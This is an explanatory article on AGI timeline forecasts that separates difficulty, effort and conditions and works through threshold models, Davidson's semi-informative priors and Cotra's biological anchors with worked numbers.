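# Separating difficulty, effort and conditions in forecasts of when AGI arrives

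## What are difficulty, effort and conditions in an AI forecast?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do almost all the work people do. Researchers have long published estimates of when somebody will build one, known as AGI timelines. A timeline may be a single year or a range of years with a probability for each. Estimates vary widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote that some of his guests put AGI two years away and others twenty.

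Disagreement about the technology explains some of that spread, but forecasters who agree about the technology can still differ just as much. In a made-up example, two forecasters agree exactly on how hard AGI is to build. Both think it will take a thousand times the computing power used to train the largest system so far. The first expects investors to keep raising their spending, so that the computing power behind the largest system grows tenfold every two years. Three tenfold increases make a thousand, so she expects AGI in six years. The second expects funding to level off, so that only cheaper chips add computing power. He thinks it will then grow tenfold every decade, so he expects AGI in thirty years. The 24-year gap comes from their different expectations about funding, so learning more about neural networks wouldn't close it.

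A third forecaster might agree with the first about both the technology and the budgets but give a later date, because she expects an electricity shortage or a ban on chip exports to make the same money buy less.

*Difficulty* is how much useful research and computing power it takes to create AGI, however fast people supply them. *Effort* is the money, researchers and computing power that people put into AI development over time. *Conditions* are everything outside that effort that affects how much it achieves or whether it can continue, such as chip prices, power supply, regulation, war and progress in other fields.

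Difficulty in this sense is the amount of input AGI requires. Nobody knows that amount, so a forecaster has to spread probability over a range of amounts. A report from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded much of the early forecasting work, does this for three inputs: time spent trying, number of AI researchers and computing power. Apart from these inputs, the only fact about AI progress the report uses is that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

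Most timelines are less explicit. In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, the machine-learning researcher Irpan (2020) moved his 50% date from 2050 to 2045 and his 10% date from 2045 to 2035, kept his 90% date at 2070, and warned readers not to expect an argument for those particular years. The dates alone don't show whether he had come to see AGI as easier or funding as more plentiful. Forecasts can also group different kinds of reasons together. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* lists both shortages of computing power and fundamental limits to the current paradigm as things that would make AGI late. New factories could end a shortage in a few years, but overcoming a limit to the paradigm would take new ideas, so forecasters would need to watch for different news about each.

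### Zhu's framework and Aird's reply

The three-way split comes from a 2020 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early debate about AGI. The exchange began with *My current framework for thinking about AGI timelines* (Zhu, 2020). At the start of 2017, Alex Zhu heard from someone he trusted that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within ten years. He left the startup he had co-founded and asked every sensible person he could find who had an opinion. After three years, he concluded that nobody really knows when AGI will arrive. But he picked out a handful of background variables because people often told him that their timelines would change significantly if they changed their view of one of them.

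There are eight of them, and all eight concern brains and evolution:

- how special human brains are among animal brains
- how uniform the neocortex is (the part of the brain behind perception, language and higher thought)
- how far inborn abilities are only shortcuts for things a brain could have learned anyway
- whether the brains of different mammals all do the same thing at different scales
- how simple the simplest brain is that would still work if scaled up
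- how close researchers are to reproducing a simple biological brain
- how small a set of principles could explain human cognition
- how well human designers can compete with evolution at making general intelligence

Each of these affects the estimate of the required input. If a human brain is a scaled-up mouse brain, then a developer who could reproduce the mouse brain would mainly need more computing power to reproduce the human one. If the simplest scalable brain is a spider's, the starting point would be even easier to reach. And if cognition is a collection of separate tricks that evolution accumulated over hundreds of millions of years, developers may have to find them one by one.

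Zhu examined the second variable at length in *How uniform is the neocortex?* (2020). The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle had proposed in 1978 that the whole neocortex runs a single general-purpose algorithm, and that a region handles vision or hearing only because of what it connects to. Zhu found the experimental support fairly compelling. When researchers fed visual signals into the auditory cortex of infant ferrets, that cortex developed into a working visual system. Blind people who learn to echolocate use their visual cortex for it, although it cannot have evolved for that purpose. Zhu also considered another explanation. Stem cells start out alike and then follow built-in programmes that depend on their location, and patches of cortex might do the same, with one hard-coded response to visual data and another to sound. Zhu leaned towards uniformity because of deep learning, which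 trains large artificial neural networks on large amounts of data. This one general method had matched or beaten people at tasks as different as classifying images and playing Go, so general learning algorithms at least exist.

The strength of that last argument depends on how closely artificial neural networks resemble the brain. Zhu conjectured that disagreement over this question was a major reason experts disagreed about timelines, citing three forecasts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had predicted since 2009 that human-level AGI would arrive in the 2020s. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who considers deep learning a wild oversimplification of the cortex, said it would take 20 to 50 years. Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, said it would take over 100 years.

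The conjecture is plausible, but no view of the cortex is enough by itself to predict a date. Even if one algorithm is enough, a forecaster still has to estimate how much computing power it needs and when anyone will be able and willing to pay for it. A prediction made in 2009 about the 2020s has to assume something about that decade's computers, but none of Zhu's eight variables covers them.

In a reply to Zhu's post, Michael Aird, a researcher on long-term strategy, wrote that the variables should inform views on how hard AGI is to develop. But a timeline also depends on how much effort people will put into developing it at various points and how "conducive" the environment will be to that effort, which the variables leave out. He quickly listed some possible factors, from chip trends to government regulation, and guessed that they matter more over long horizons and where AI has large effects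 well before AGI. He also doubted whether effort and conditions can be cleanly separated.

Aird said that he was far from an expert on timelines and had no particular reason to think his factors would explain people's disagreements better than Zhu's did. He added that most experts might already agree about his factors or think them minor.

That concession shows how both men could be right. Zhu's test picks up the variables that people's estimates depended on in conversation. A factor that everybody takes for granted would seldom come up, even if the date depends heavily on it. If everyone Zhu spoke to assumed that spending on AI would keep rising, spending would explain none of the differences between their estimates, and they would all be wrong in the same direction if the rise stopped. A list of what divides forecasters is therefore a poor checklist for making a forecast, but it can be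 a very good guide to which argument to have next, which is closer to what Zhu wanted from it.

Zhu seems never to have finished the series. LessWrong's index dates the opening post to 30 March 2020, and two of the eight promised instalments followed. *How special are human brains among animal brains?* covered the first variable on 1 April, and the neocortex post, which still announced further posts, came out on 4 May. The other six do not appear to have come out, nor do two concluding posts that were to combine the variables into an overall view. That is unfortunate here, because Zhu would have had to make assumptions about effort and conditions to get from eight facts about brains to a number of years.

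Later in 2020 Aird compiled a list of crucial questions about the long-term future for Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies existential risk. Under the timeline of AI developments he asked how "hard" they are and how much "effort" will go into them. He asked the same two questions about biotechnology and nanotechnology. Conditions, the third factor he had distinguished earlier, have no separate entry, though he covered some of them in nearby questions. He asked which past trends are relevant and whether they will continue, and whether there will be a hardware overhang, meaning that enough computing power for AGI already exists when the right software arrives. War has its own entry elsewhere in the list, and AI policy appears as a way of reducing risk, but he didn't link either to the AI timeline. Aird didn't explain why he left conditions out as a separate entry. His doubt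 about telling effort and conditions apart may have contributed, or he may have wanted to keep the list short.

### What counts as AGI

Difficulty, effort and conditions mean little until a forecaster defines AGI. Irpan defines it as a system that matches or exceeds humans at almost all economically valuable work, by which he means 95% or more. He prefers this definition because it focuses on what changes society most and leaves open how developers build the system.

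The definition of AGI directly affects how difficult it is to reach. A system that does 95% of paid work presumably needs less input than one that does all of it, and a system that works only at a computer needs less than one that can also fit a boiler. A forecaster who holds every other belief fixed will give a later date for the harder target. This makes it hard to combine forecasts that use different definitions. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* examines an overall estimate that Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, based on several technical reports. The reports define "transformative AI" in different ways, and Karnofsky wanted a forecast for PASTA, his term for AI that automates scientific and technological advance. He argued that the reports all refer to something at least as capable as PASTA, so their probabilities should, if anything, be too low for it. The critique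 mostly agrees with him about the direction but asks for a more concrete definition, without which a reader cannot tell how comparable the forecasts are.

The definition of AGI can also make a forecast depend on conditions. If AGI means a system with certain abilities, it arrives when the system works. If it means a certain effect on the economy, it arrives only after firms have adopted the system, and adoption depends on law, habit and capital as well as on AI. The two dates could be far apart. *My AI Opinions* predicts that, in most of the futures it considers, superhuman AI will exist before AI in the human range has finished spreading.

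### Measuring input and progress

The most common unit for the required input is *training compute*, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Forecasters can use it to put numbers on biological arguments like Zhu's. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, as the Alignment Newsletter summarised it, rests on the assumption that training a model which uses about as much computation as a human brain will probably produce transformative AI. A forecaster can then estimate how much calculation the training would take and when somebody could afford it. These estimates are so uncertain that forecasters usually count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

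Raw calculation is an incomplete measure because methods also improve, letting the same computing power achieve more. This improvement is called *algorithmic progress*. Multiplying training compute by the gain from algorithmic progress gives *effective compute*. If a developer trains its next model with ten times the computing power, and better methods make each calculation achieve as much as three did before, effective compute rises thirtyfold. A forecaster can then state difficulty as a single amount of effective compute, with both hardware and better methods counting towards it.

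A *time horizon* measures the output of AI development. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system completes with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. The evaluation organisation METR measures it by giving models tasks whose human completion times it has estimated. The trend in time horizons shows how fast abilities have grown under the effort and conditions of the period measured. To get a date for AGI from this trend, a forecaster must also judge how long a horizon AGI requires and whether the same growth will continue.

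*Takeoff* is different from timelines, though the two are often discussed together. On LessWrong's index page, *AI Timelines*, timelines concern how long it will be until some milestone, while takeoff concerns how fast growth will be after AI reaches human level and whether it will occur in a single project or across the whole economy. People, including Aird, also use *slow takeoff* to mean that AI has large effects on the economy and on research for years before AGI exists. A slow takeoff of this kind can affect when AGI arrives, because the early effects can change how much money goes into AI and how governments treat it.

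Forecasters easily overlook that kind of change. Kokotajlo (2020) observed in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities* that people reasoning about advanced AGI imagine it by default in a world much like the present one, although almost everyone agrees that the world will be importantly different by then. A forecaster who does the same assumes, without deciding to, that effort and conditions will stay much as they are now.

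Estimating each factor separately may not fix this. Multiplying three guesses together could give a worse forecast than making one, and Aird himself suspected that two of his factors overlap. The first question is therefore whether forecasters should separate difficulty, effort and conditions at all. If they should, where does the evidence support the division, and where would it be arbitrary? And how does the weight of each factor change when the horizon is fifty years instead of ten, or when AI gradually transforms the economy before AGI arrives?

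## How do the three combine into a date?

The simplest way to combine the three factors is to suppose that AGI arrives as soon as developers have supplied as much input as it requires. Call the required input D, and let F(x) be the probability that a forecaster gives to D being x or less. X(t) stands for the useful input that developers have supplied by time t. AGI exists by time t if X(t) has reached D, so

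P(AGI by t) = F(X(t))

Useful input is effort multiplied by the useful input that conditions allow per unit of effort, or X = E × C. For example, if E is the money spent on the largest training run so far and C is the amount of computation a dollar buys, X is that run's training compute. Difficulty appears only in F, effort only in E and conditions only in C, but the date depends on E and C only through their product.

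A forecaster also has to decide what happens to X in bad years. If X measures the largest training run so far, it stays at its record when developers can afford only smaller runs. If it measures total researcher-years, it keeps rising as long as anyone is still working. A legal limit on the size of training runs would stop the first measure from rising, while a hiring freeze would only slow the second.

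### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster sets today's useful input at 1 and thinks AGI requires somewhere between 1 and 1,000,000. She gives each of the six orders of magnitude in that range a probability of one sixth. She also expects useful input to grow tenfold a year, so each year covers one order of magnitude. Her probability that AGI has arrived after t years is therefore t/6, and her median is year 3.

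Now she changes one assumption at a time.

- **Growth slows.** After year 2, X grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or a little over threefold. By then X has covered two of the three orders of magnitude that it needs to reach the median. The third takes two years instead of one, so the median moves to year 4.
- **Growth stops for two years.** A war or a moratorium holds X still from the end of year 2 to the end of year 4. The median moves to year 5.
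- **Productivity doubles once.** Chips fall to half their price at the start, so the same money buys twice as much. A doubling is 0.3 orders of magnitude, and the median comes forward by about 0.3 years, or less than four months.
- **AGI is harder.** The whole range moves up by one order of magnitude and now runs from 10 to 10,000,000. The median moves to year 4.

The same arithmetic gives the years in which her probability reaches 10% and 90%.

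| Assumption | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.6 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Growth halves after year 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Two-year standstill after year 2 | 0.6 | 5 | 7.4 |
| Productivity doubles at the start | 0.3 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Requirement ten times higher | 1.6 | 4 | 6.4 |

Slower growth and a higher requirement give the same median but very different forecasts. The higher requirement delays every date by one year, while slower growth leaves the early dates unchanged and delays the 90% date by more than three years. Publishing only the median hides this difference.

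Publishing three dates helps, but it isn't always enough to show why a forecast changed. Irpan moved only his earlier dates, which could reflect either an expected funding surge that later levels off or a new belief that AGI may need little input.

The example also shows how to convert difficulty into time. The delay in years is the extra requirement in orders of magnitude, divided by the orders of magnitude X gains each year. If X grew tenfold a decade instead of tenfold a year, a tenfold higher requirement would delay AGI by ten years, and a one-off doubling of productivity would bring it forward by three. A forecaster who says that AGI now looks ten years harder than she thought is therefore also making an assumption about effort and conditions. She is unlikely to know exactly how fast X will grow, especially in distant decades.

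### Problems of unknown difficulty

The example depends on a flat distribution over orders of magnitude. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave a reason for that choice in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He wanted to help people choose between research projects when they have little idea of the chances of success. His examples included fusion power, the Goldbach conjecture and machine superintelligence. A sequel, *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, used the model to estimate benefit per dollar.

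He defined difficulty as a threshold D, the amount of resources needed to solve the problem. Spending less than D doesn't solve it even partly. People can estimate D quite well for a task like giving every child a laptop, but for the problems he had in mind, they don't know even its order of magnitude. As a test for this kind of ignorance, he proposed that no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than 30% of the probability. The worked example passes, with 17% in each tenfold range. A forecaster who spread her probability evenly over only three orders of magnitude would fail, because each would hold 33%.

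Somebody this uncertain should have a fairly smooth, wide distribution on a logarithmic scale, and Cotton-Barratt proposed treating it as flat across the plausible range. If x is the lowest plausible requirement and y the highest, the chance of success before resources reach z is

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

Here x and y describe difficulty and z is effort. With x = 1 and y = 1,000,000, this gives the t/6 in the worked example. Every doubling of total resources within the range adds the same probability. The flat line is an approximation, since real beliefs would taper off at both ends, but it's easy to work with, and he thought it could improve on many existing estimates.

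He also gave two cases in which it fails. If a task contains a large predictable part, the requirement can't fall below what that part requires and may cluster just above it. If people already know a slow, laborious method that is sure to work, the distribution has a spike at the amount that method requires, because nobody would need more.

This model has no separate term for conditions. Cotton-Barratt treated resources as interchangeable, so a dollar spent in a bad year counts as much as a dollar spent in a good one. He acknowledged that this is a simplification and that researchers can be lucky or unlucky, but he expected that correcting for both would change little. That may be reasonable for comparing two projects today, but it is a stronger assumption for a forecast spanning decades, because the amount of computation a dollar buys can change by orders of magnitude. Multiplying resources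 by C before comparing them with D would fix this.

Failure so far is evidence about difficulty. If developers have spent z without success, then D exceeds z, and a forecaster should discard the part of her distribution below z and scale up the rest. Suppose two years pass without AGI in the worked example. The requirement now lies between 100 and 1,000,000, with a median of 10,000, which X reaches in year 4. The median date is now a year later, although the forecaster has changed none of her assumptions.

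The *hazard rate*, which is the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before, rises from 1/6 in the first year to 1/5 in the second and 1/4 in the third. It rises because the requirement has a firm upper limit, so each year without AGI leaves fewer possible values for it.

Failure has a different effect if no known amount of input would almost certainly be enough. For somebody who knows nothing about the scale of a problem, Cotton-Barratt considered a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very high requirements. Under this distribution, the next tenfold increase in resources has the same chance of success however many earlier tenfold increases have failed. Two forecasters could therefore agree about today's odds and future effort but disagree about the hazard rate in twenty years, because only one of them believes there is a known amount that would almost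 certainly be enough.

### Difficulty as resistance to progress

Other models describe difficulty as resistance to each step of progress. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed that the rate of change in a system's intelligence equals *optimization power* divided by *recalcitrance*. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. He was mainly interested in how fast AI would advance after reaching human level, but the ratio applies just as well to the years before. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote it as

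dI/dt = O/R

where I is intelligence, O is effort and R is difficulty.

A little algebra connects this ratio to the threshold model. If recalcitrance depends only on the system's current intelligence, the equation rearranges to R dI = O dt. Adding up both sides from now until AGI gives the total recalcitrance on the left, which is the required input D, and the total effort on the right. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of the next step, so D is the difficulty of all the remaining steps together. If good conditions divide the recalcitrance of every step by C, developers need the product of effort and conditions, O × C, to add up to D over time, as in the threshold model.

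Benthall pointed out that Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance, so the ratio can help organise an argument but can't produce a date. He also showed that growth depends heavily on how recalcitrance changes. Suppose optimization power is the sum of a fixed contribution from human researchers and a contribution from the system itself that is proportional to its intelligence. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, perhaps because researchers find the easy improvements first, growth settles to a constant amount per year. A forecaster who estimates only the difficulty of the next step can't tell which kind of growth to expect.

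Benthall then asked what could limit a system that tries to get better at prediction by itself. Its calculations can't be more than perfectly accurate, and its hardware limits its speed. Once it reaches those limits, it needs better hardware and more data, and their cost depends on its environment. He concluded that an intelligence explosion is unlikely, though he allowed that his argument isn't decisive. The argument gives little reason to expect AGI itself to arrive later, since human developers buy hardware and collect data all the time. But it does show that recalcitrance, as Bostrom used the term, includes some conditions, since a chip shortage would raise it without making intelligence harder to engineer.

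Economists have a version of the same idea that they can fit to data. Charles Jones proposed in 1995 that new ideas come from researchers working with the ideas they already have. A common form of his equation is

dA/dt = δ × A^(1−β) × L^λ

In Jones's equation, A is the level of technology, δ is a constant for researchers' productivity, and L is the number of researchers, which represents effort. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output. Difficulty is mostly represented by β, which measures how much harder each further percentage improvement becomes as technology advances. The rest of the difficulty is how high A must rise before AGI is possible. The equation has no separate term for conditions, but a forecaster could let δ vary to represent them.

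The equation also implies a threshold. If λ is 1 and technology starts from a very low level, A depends only on the total researcher-years so far, and raising A tenfold means multiplying that total by 10^β. The total must therefore rise tenfold if β is 1 and a hundredfold if β is 2. Two forecasters who agree on what an AGI needs to be able to do can still disagree by a factor of ten about the required input because they assume different values of β.

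If λ is below 1, the timing of the work also matters. With λ at 0.5, a hundred researchers working for one year contribute 10 units, while twenty-five researchers working for four years contribute 20, even though both groups put in a hundred researcher-years. Researcher-years are then a poor unit for difficulty, because the number required depends on how fast people supply them, and a forecaster would first have to convert them into units of contribution.

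### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The most complete application of these ideas is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), Open Philanthropy's report on time, researchers and computing power. Davidson imagined somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns only how much input has gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet. Davidson asked what probability such a person should give to AGI arriving by 2036. By AGI he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

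He treated AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The *first-trial probability*, written 1/N, is the chance of success a forecaster would have given the first trial before anybody had tried, so N represents difficulty. The *trial definition* sets how much input counts as one trial, and therefore how a forecaster measures effort.

A third setting controls how fast failure changes the forecaster's mind. Davidson usually used one *virtual success*, which means reasoning as if one success had already occurred in N imaginary trials. After n real failures there has been one success in N + n trials, so the next trial has a chance of 1/(N + n) of succeeding and (N + n − 1)/(N + n) of failing. If it fails, the following one has a chance of (N + n)/(N + n + 1) of failing, and so on. To get the chance that all of the next m trials fail, a forecaster multiplies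 these fractions together. The top of each cancels the bottom of the one before, leaving (N + n − 1)/(N + n + m − 1). The chance of at least one success is therefore

m / (N + n + m − 1)

Davidson began with Laplace's rule of succession, which amounts to setting N at 2. After 64 years of failure from 1956 to 2020, the rule gives a 16/81, or 20%, chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and a 91% chance in the first ten. Changing the length of a trial from a year to a month would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%, although nothing about AI would have changed. Davidson concluded that the rule leaves out what everybody knew in 1956, that ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once.

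With his preferred N of 300, the formula gives 16/379, or 4%. Setting n to zero gives his distribution over difficulty as it would have stood in 1956. The chance of success within m trials is then m/(N + m − 1), which reaches one half after 299 years. This distribution is the F of the threshold model, with trials as the unit of input. Discarding the probability on the first 64 trials and scaling up the rest, as Cotton-Barratt recommends, gives exactly the same 4%.

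Because N is so large, 64 years of failure only lower the chance of AGI in the next year from 1/300 to 1/364. So people who think decades of failure make AGI very unlikely soon are relying mainly on an earlier belief that it was hard.

#### Choosing a value for difficulty

In the Open Philanthropy report, Davidson chose N by comparing AGI with four other groups of problems. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 past successes, which took a median of 75 years. Such lists leave out the failures, so he cautiously estimated a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to an N of about 300. Technologies that transformed work and society have been so rare that N should be above 130. Notable mathematical conjectures, for which he had the best data, suggest about 170, but he doubted that they resemble AGI. Scientists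 were trying to build many transformative technologies in 2020, but he expected few to arrive within ten years, which suggests that N should be above 100.

Davidson called all of these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 100 to 1,000. In calendar years, that range gives probabilities of AGI by 2036 from 9% down to 1.5%. No other setting changes the result as much. Using half a virtual success instead of one, for example, lowers the central figure only from 4.2% to 3.6%. The model also makes the first year of research the most likely to succeed, which is unrealistic. Davidson tested a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success much less likely. With the chance of AGI within the first century held fixed, requiring two achievements gave 5.4% and requiring a hundred gave 6.9%.

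Comparing AGI with other projects makes it harder to keep the three factors separate. How long the 11 successful technologies took depended on how hard they were, how many people worked on them and what was happening around them. An N in calendar years therefore already has ordinary effort and ordinary conditions built into it.

#### Counting researchers

Davidson dealt with part of this by defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far. He derived this definition from Jones's equation with λ set to 1, and he needed β to be positive. As evidence for this, he pointed out that the number of researchers grew exponentially during the 20th century while technology advanced at a roughly constant rate. He also assumed that each 1% improvement in AI technology has the same chance of producing AGI.

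He then took the growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States, about 4.3% a year between 1930 and 2014, as the normal rate for a research field. If AI research had grown at that rate, he reasoned, the answer should be the same 4% as before. He put its actual growth at about 11% a year, based on the number of peer-reviewed AI papers.

At 11%, each calendar year contains about 2.5 times as many 1% increases as it would at 4.3%. The 64 past years then count as about 159 ordinary years and the 16 future years as about 40. With N still at 300, the formula gives 40/498, or 8%. Past failures count for more, which lowers the estimate, but future trials also count for more, and because N stays the same, they make up a larger share of the total.

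If the number of researchers grows at the same rate before and after 2020, the probability can't exceed 16/80, or 20%, however high that rate is. To get a higher figure, a forecaster would have to either start the count later or expect growth to speed up.

The 8% also depends heavily on the growth rates. Davidson's sources put the growth of AI research at anywhere from 3% to 21% a year, which would change the 8% to between 3% and 11%. If 8.6% is the normal growth rate for a research field, his central estimate falls to about 5%. Growth in effort raises the forecast only to the extent that it exceeds the growth already assumed in the estimate of difficulty.

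A plateau in the number of researchers also matters, because each further 1% increase then takes longer. In one of Davidson's calculations, the number grows by about 13% a year until 2100 and then stays constant. AGI then has a 40% chance of taking more than 150 years of research and still a 32% chance of taking more than 10,000.

#### Counting computing power

Davidson's third kind of trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power ever used to develop an AI system. He started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which took about 3 × 10^23 calculations and cost about $4.6 million to train. He expected a dollar to buy 100 times as much calculation by 2036. In his conservative case, the largest training run in 2036 costs $100 million, about 22 times as much as GPT-3, so it uses about 2,200 times as much computing power. In his aggressive case, it costs $100 billion and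 uses more than two million times as much. Spending is the effort in E × C, and the price of calculation is one of the conditions.

His central estimate with these trials is 15%, but it averages four models that also differ on difficulty. One of them is Cotton-Barratt's flat distribution, which runs from 10^21 calculations, roughly what it takes to run a human brain for two weeks, to 10^41, an estimate of all the calculation that animal nervous systems did during evolution. Davidson reserved 20% of the probability for requirements above that, which leaves 4% for each of the 20 orders of magnitude. GPT-3 had already covered about two and a half of them without producing AGI, so about 90% of the probability remained. The conservative case covers another 3.3 orders of magnitude, or 13 of the remaining 90 percentage points, which gives 15%. The aggressive case, which differs only in spending,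 covers 6.3 and gives just under 30%.

The model closest to his earlier calculations keeps N at 300, starts counting trials in 1956 and gives 11%, so taking computing power into account explains most of the rise from 4% to 15%. Two of the other models raise the average further because they start counting trials only once computing power reached 10^21, so decades of earlier failure barely lower the probability of AGI. This later start reflects a view about which failures are evidence of difficulty, and has little to do with how fast computing power is growing.

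Even the 11% depends on how much computing power research is assumed to be worth. Davidson assumed that doubling total researcher-years does as much for AI as doubling computing power five times. He based this on image recognition, where better methods had cut the computing power needed for a given performance 44-fold in seven years, while total researcher-years had roughly doubled. If one doubling of research is instead worth ten doublings of computing power, the conservative case gives only 4.4%, barely more than the estimate from counting calendar years.

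| What counts as a trial | AGI by 2036, central estimate | Range in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 1.5% to 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 8% | 2% to 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power | 15% | 2% to 25% |

Davidson weighed the three approaches together, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Plausible choices gave anything from 1% to 18%.

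Conditions get much less attention than the other two factors. The compute trials include the falling price of computation, but a war or a ban on large training runs would have to be reflected in the forecasts of researcher numbers or spending. Davidson saw the results as a starting point, to which people would add evidence about what AI systems can do. He warned that his near-term probabilities were too high because the AI systems of the time were far from AGI.

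These estimates are from 2021, and some of their inputs are out of date. Davidson calculated that if 2025 ended without AGI, his overall figure for 2036 should fall from 8.0% to 4.6%. The figure falls because five trials move from the future to the past. In the calendar-year formula, this lowers the numerator from 16 to 11 and leaves the denominator at 379, so the probability falls from 4.2% to 2.9%.

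Growth in inputs can instead raise the probability of AGI by a given date. Developers have trained much larger models since GPT-3, so a forecaster using compute trials today should count those runs as failures and then make a new forecast of spending. In Davidson's conservative case, the largest training run reaches $100 million only in 2036. If spending passes that level early and keeps rising, there will be more trials by 2036 than he allowed for, and the probability of AGI by then should be higher even if the forecaster's view of difficulty in 1956 stays the same.

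## How do current models measure difficulty?

Davidson chose his value for difficulty by comparing AGI with other ambitious projects, and he deliberately left out what AI systems could already do. A narrower estimate needs evidence about intelligence itself. Some comes from the human brain, which achieves general intelligence with an amount of computation that researchers can roughly estimate. Forecasters can also track how the abilities of existing AI systems grow as developers add computing power and improve methods.

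A measure of difficulty alone would stay the same if AI funding halved tomorrow. Estimates based on the brain come close to meeting this standard. Estimates based on AI performance use more direct evidence, but forecasters must make an assumption about effort to produce them.

### Biological anchors

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, used the brain to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. She defined this as a single model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated the computation needed with the algorithms and architectures of 2020, and separately estimated when a developer could afford that much. These two estimates correspond to F and X in the threshold model.

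Nobody knows which quantity in biology corresponds to training an AI system, so she used six candidates, or *anchors*. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published a guide to the report with these medians and weights:

| Anchor | What training would resemble | Median calculations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
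| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback over years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback over 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
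| Evolution | All nervous-system activity since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

Cotra also adjusted the anchors for what AI had and hadn't achieved. The biological figures for the lifetime anchor gave about 10^27 calculations. She raised this to 10^28, partly because human designs are usually less efficient than nature's. The lower figure also implied a substantial chance that a system trained with as much computing power as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, would have been transformative. As in Cotton-Barratt's model, failure so far raised the estimate of difficulty.

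The neural network anchors carry 65% of the weight. For these, Cotra used the formula

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

(This F is a quantity of computation, unrelated to the probability function F(x) above.) The terms are:

- **F** is the number of calculations the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. She centred it on 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain.
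- **P** is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. She centred it on 3 × 10^14, slightly fewer than the synapses in a human brain.
- **K × P^α** is the number of data points the model needs. K and α describe how data requirements grow with the number of parameters.
- **H** is the *effective horizon length*, the subjective seconds of experience that make up one data point. A data point has to be long enough to show whether a small change has made the model better or worse.

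H is the length of time one data point spans, and is unrelated to METR's time horizons. For a model that answers customer-service calls, H might be a few minutes or much less, because the right reply seldom depends on how the call ends. But a transformative model may need abilities that natural selection optimised over generations, in which case H could be years. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Since the formula multiplies by H, a horizon ten times longer means training takes ten times as much compute.

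The formula leaves out budgets, chip prices and calendar years, which she introduces when she estimates what developers can afford. According to Epoch AI, she assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country. The price of computation would halve about every 2.5 years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude. Algorithms would double in efficiency every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor.

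If the doubling time for algorithms is 2.5 years, these rates add up to 1.3 doublings of effective compute a year, or 0.39 orders of magnitude. The medians for short and long horizons are five orders of magnitude apart, or about 13 years of growth at that rate. If spending stopped growing, the same growth would take about 21 years. A forecaster can change the spending assumption without changing the estimates taken from the brain.

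Algorithmic progress fits the division less well. Researchers produce it, so it should slow if there are fewer of them, but Cotra projected it as a trend over time with no term for the number of researchers. Her requirement is also an estimate of the compute needed to train a model with 2020 methods.

Combining the two halves of Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She thought the near-term probabilities were too high because obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and the long-term ones too low because researchers would probably find routes other than scaling up 2020 methods.

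Cotra's way of dividing the forecast into inputs has stayed in use longer than her estimates. Epoch AI later built an interactive forecast in which users can adjust investment, hardware, algorithmic progress and the compute requirement separately. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, by the Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar, compares forecasts from a tournament with some of Cotra's inputs.

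### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, published its current model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* in December 2025. The team wrote that brain comparisons had a surprisingly good record. Ray Kurzweil, for example, used them in about 2000 to predict AGI in the late 2020s. But the team thought that trends in AI performance now gave better evidence about the required input.

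The model's first milestone is an *Automated Coder*, an AI good enough at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. For the calculations, the team defined it more exactly as an AI that, if brought back to the present and run on 5% of a company's computing power, would match the output of all the company's human coders working without AI.

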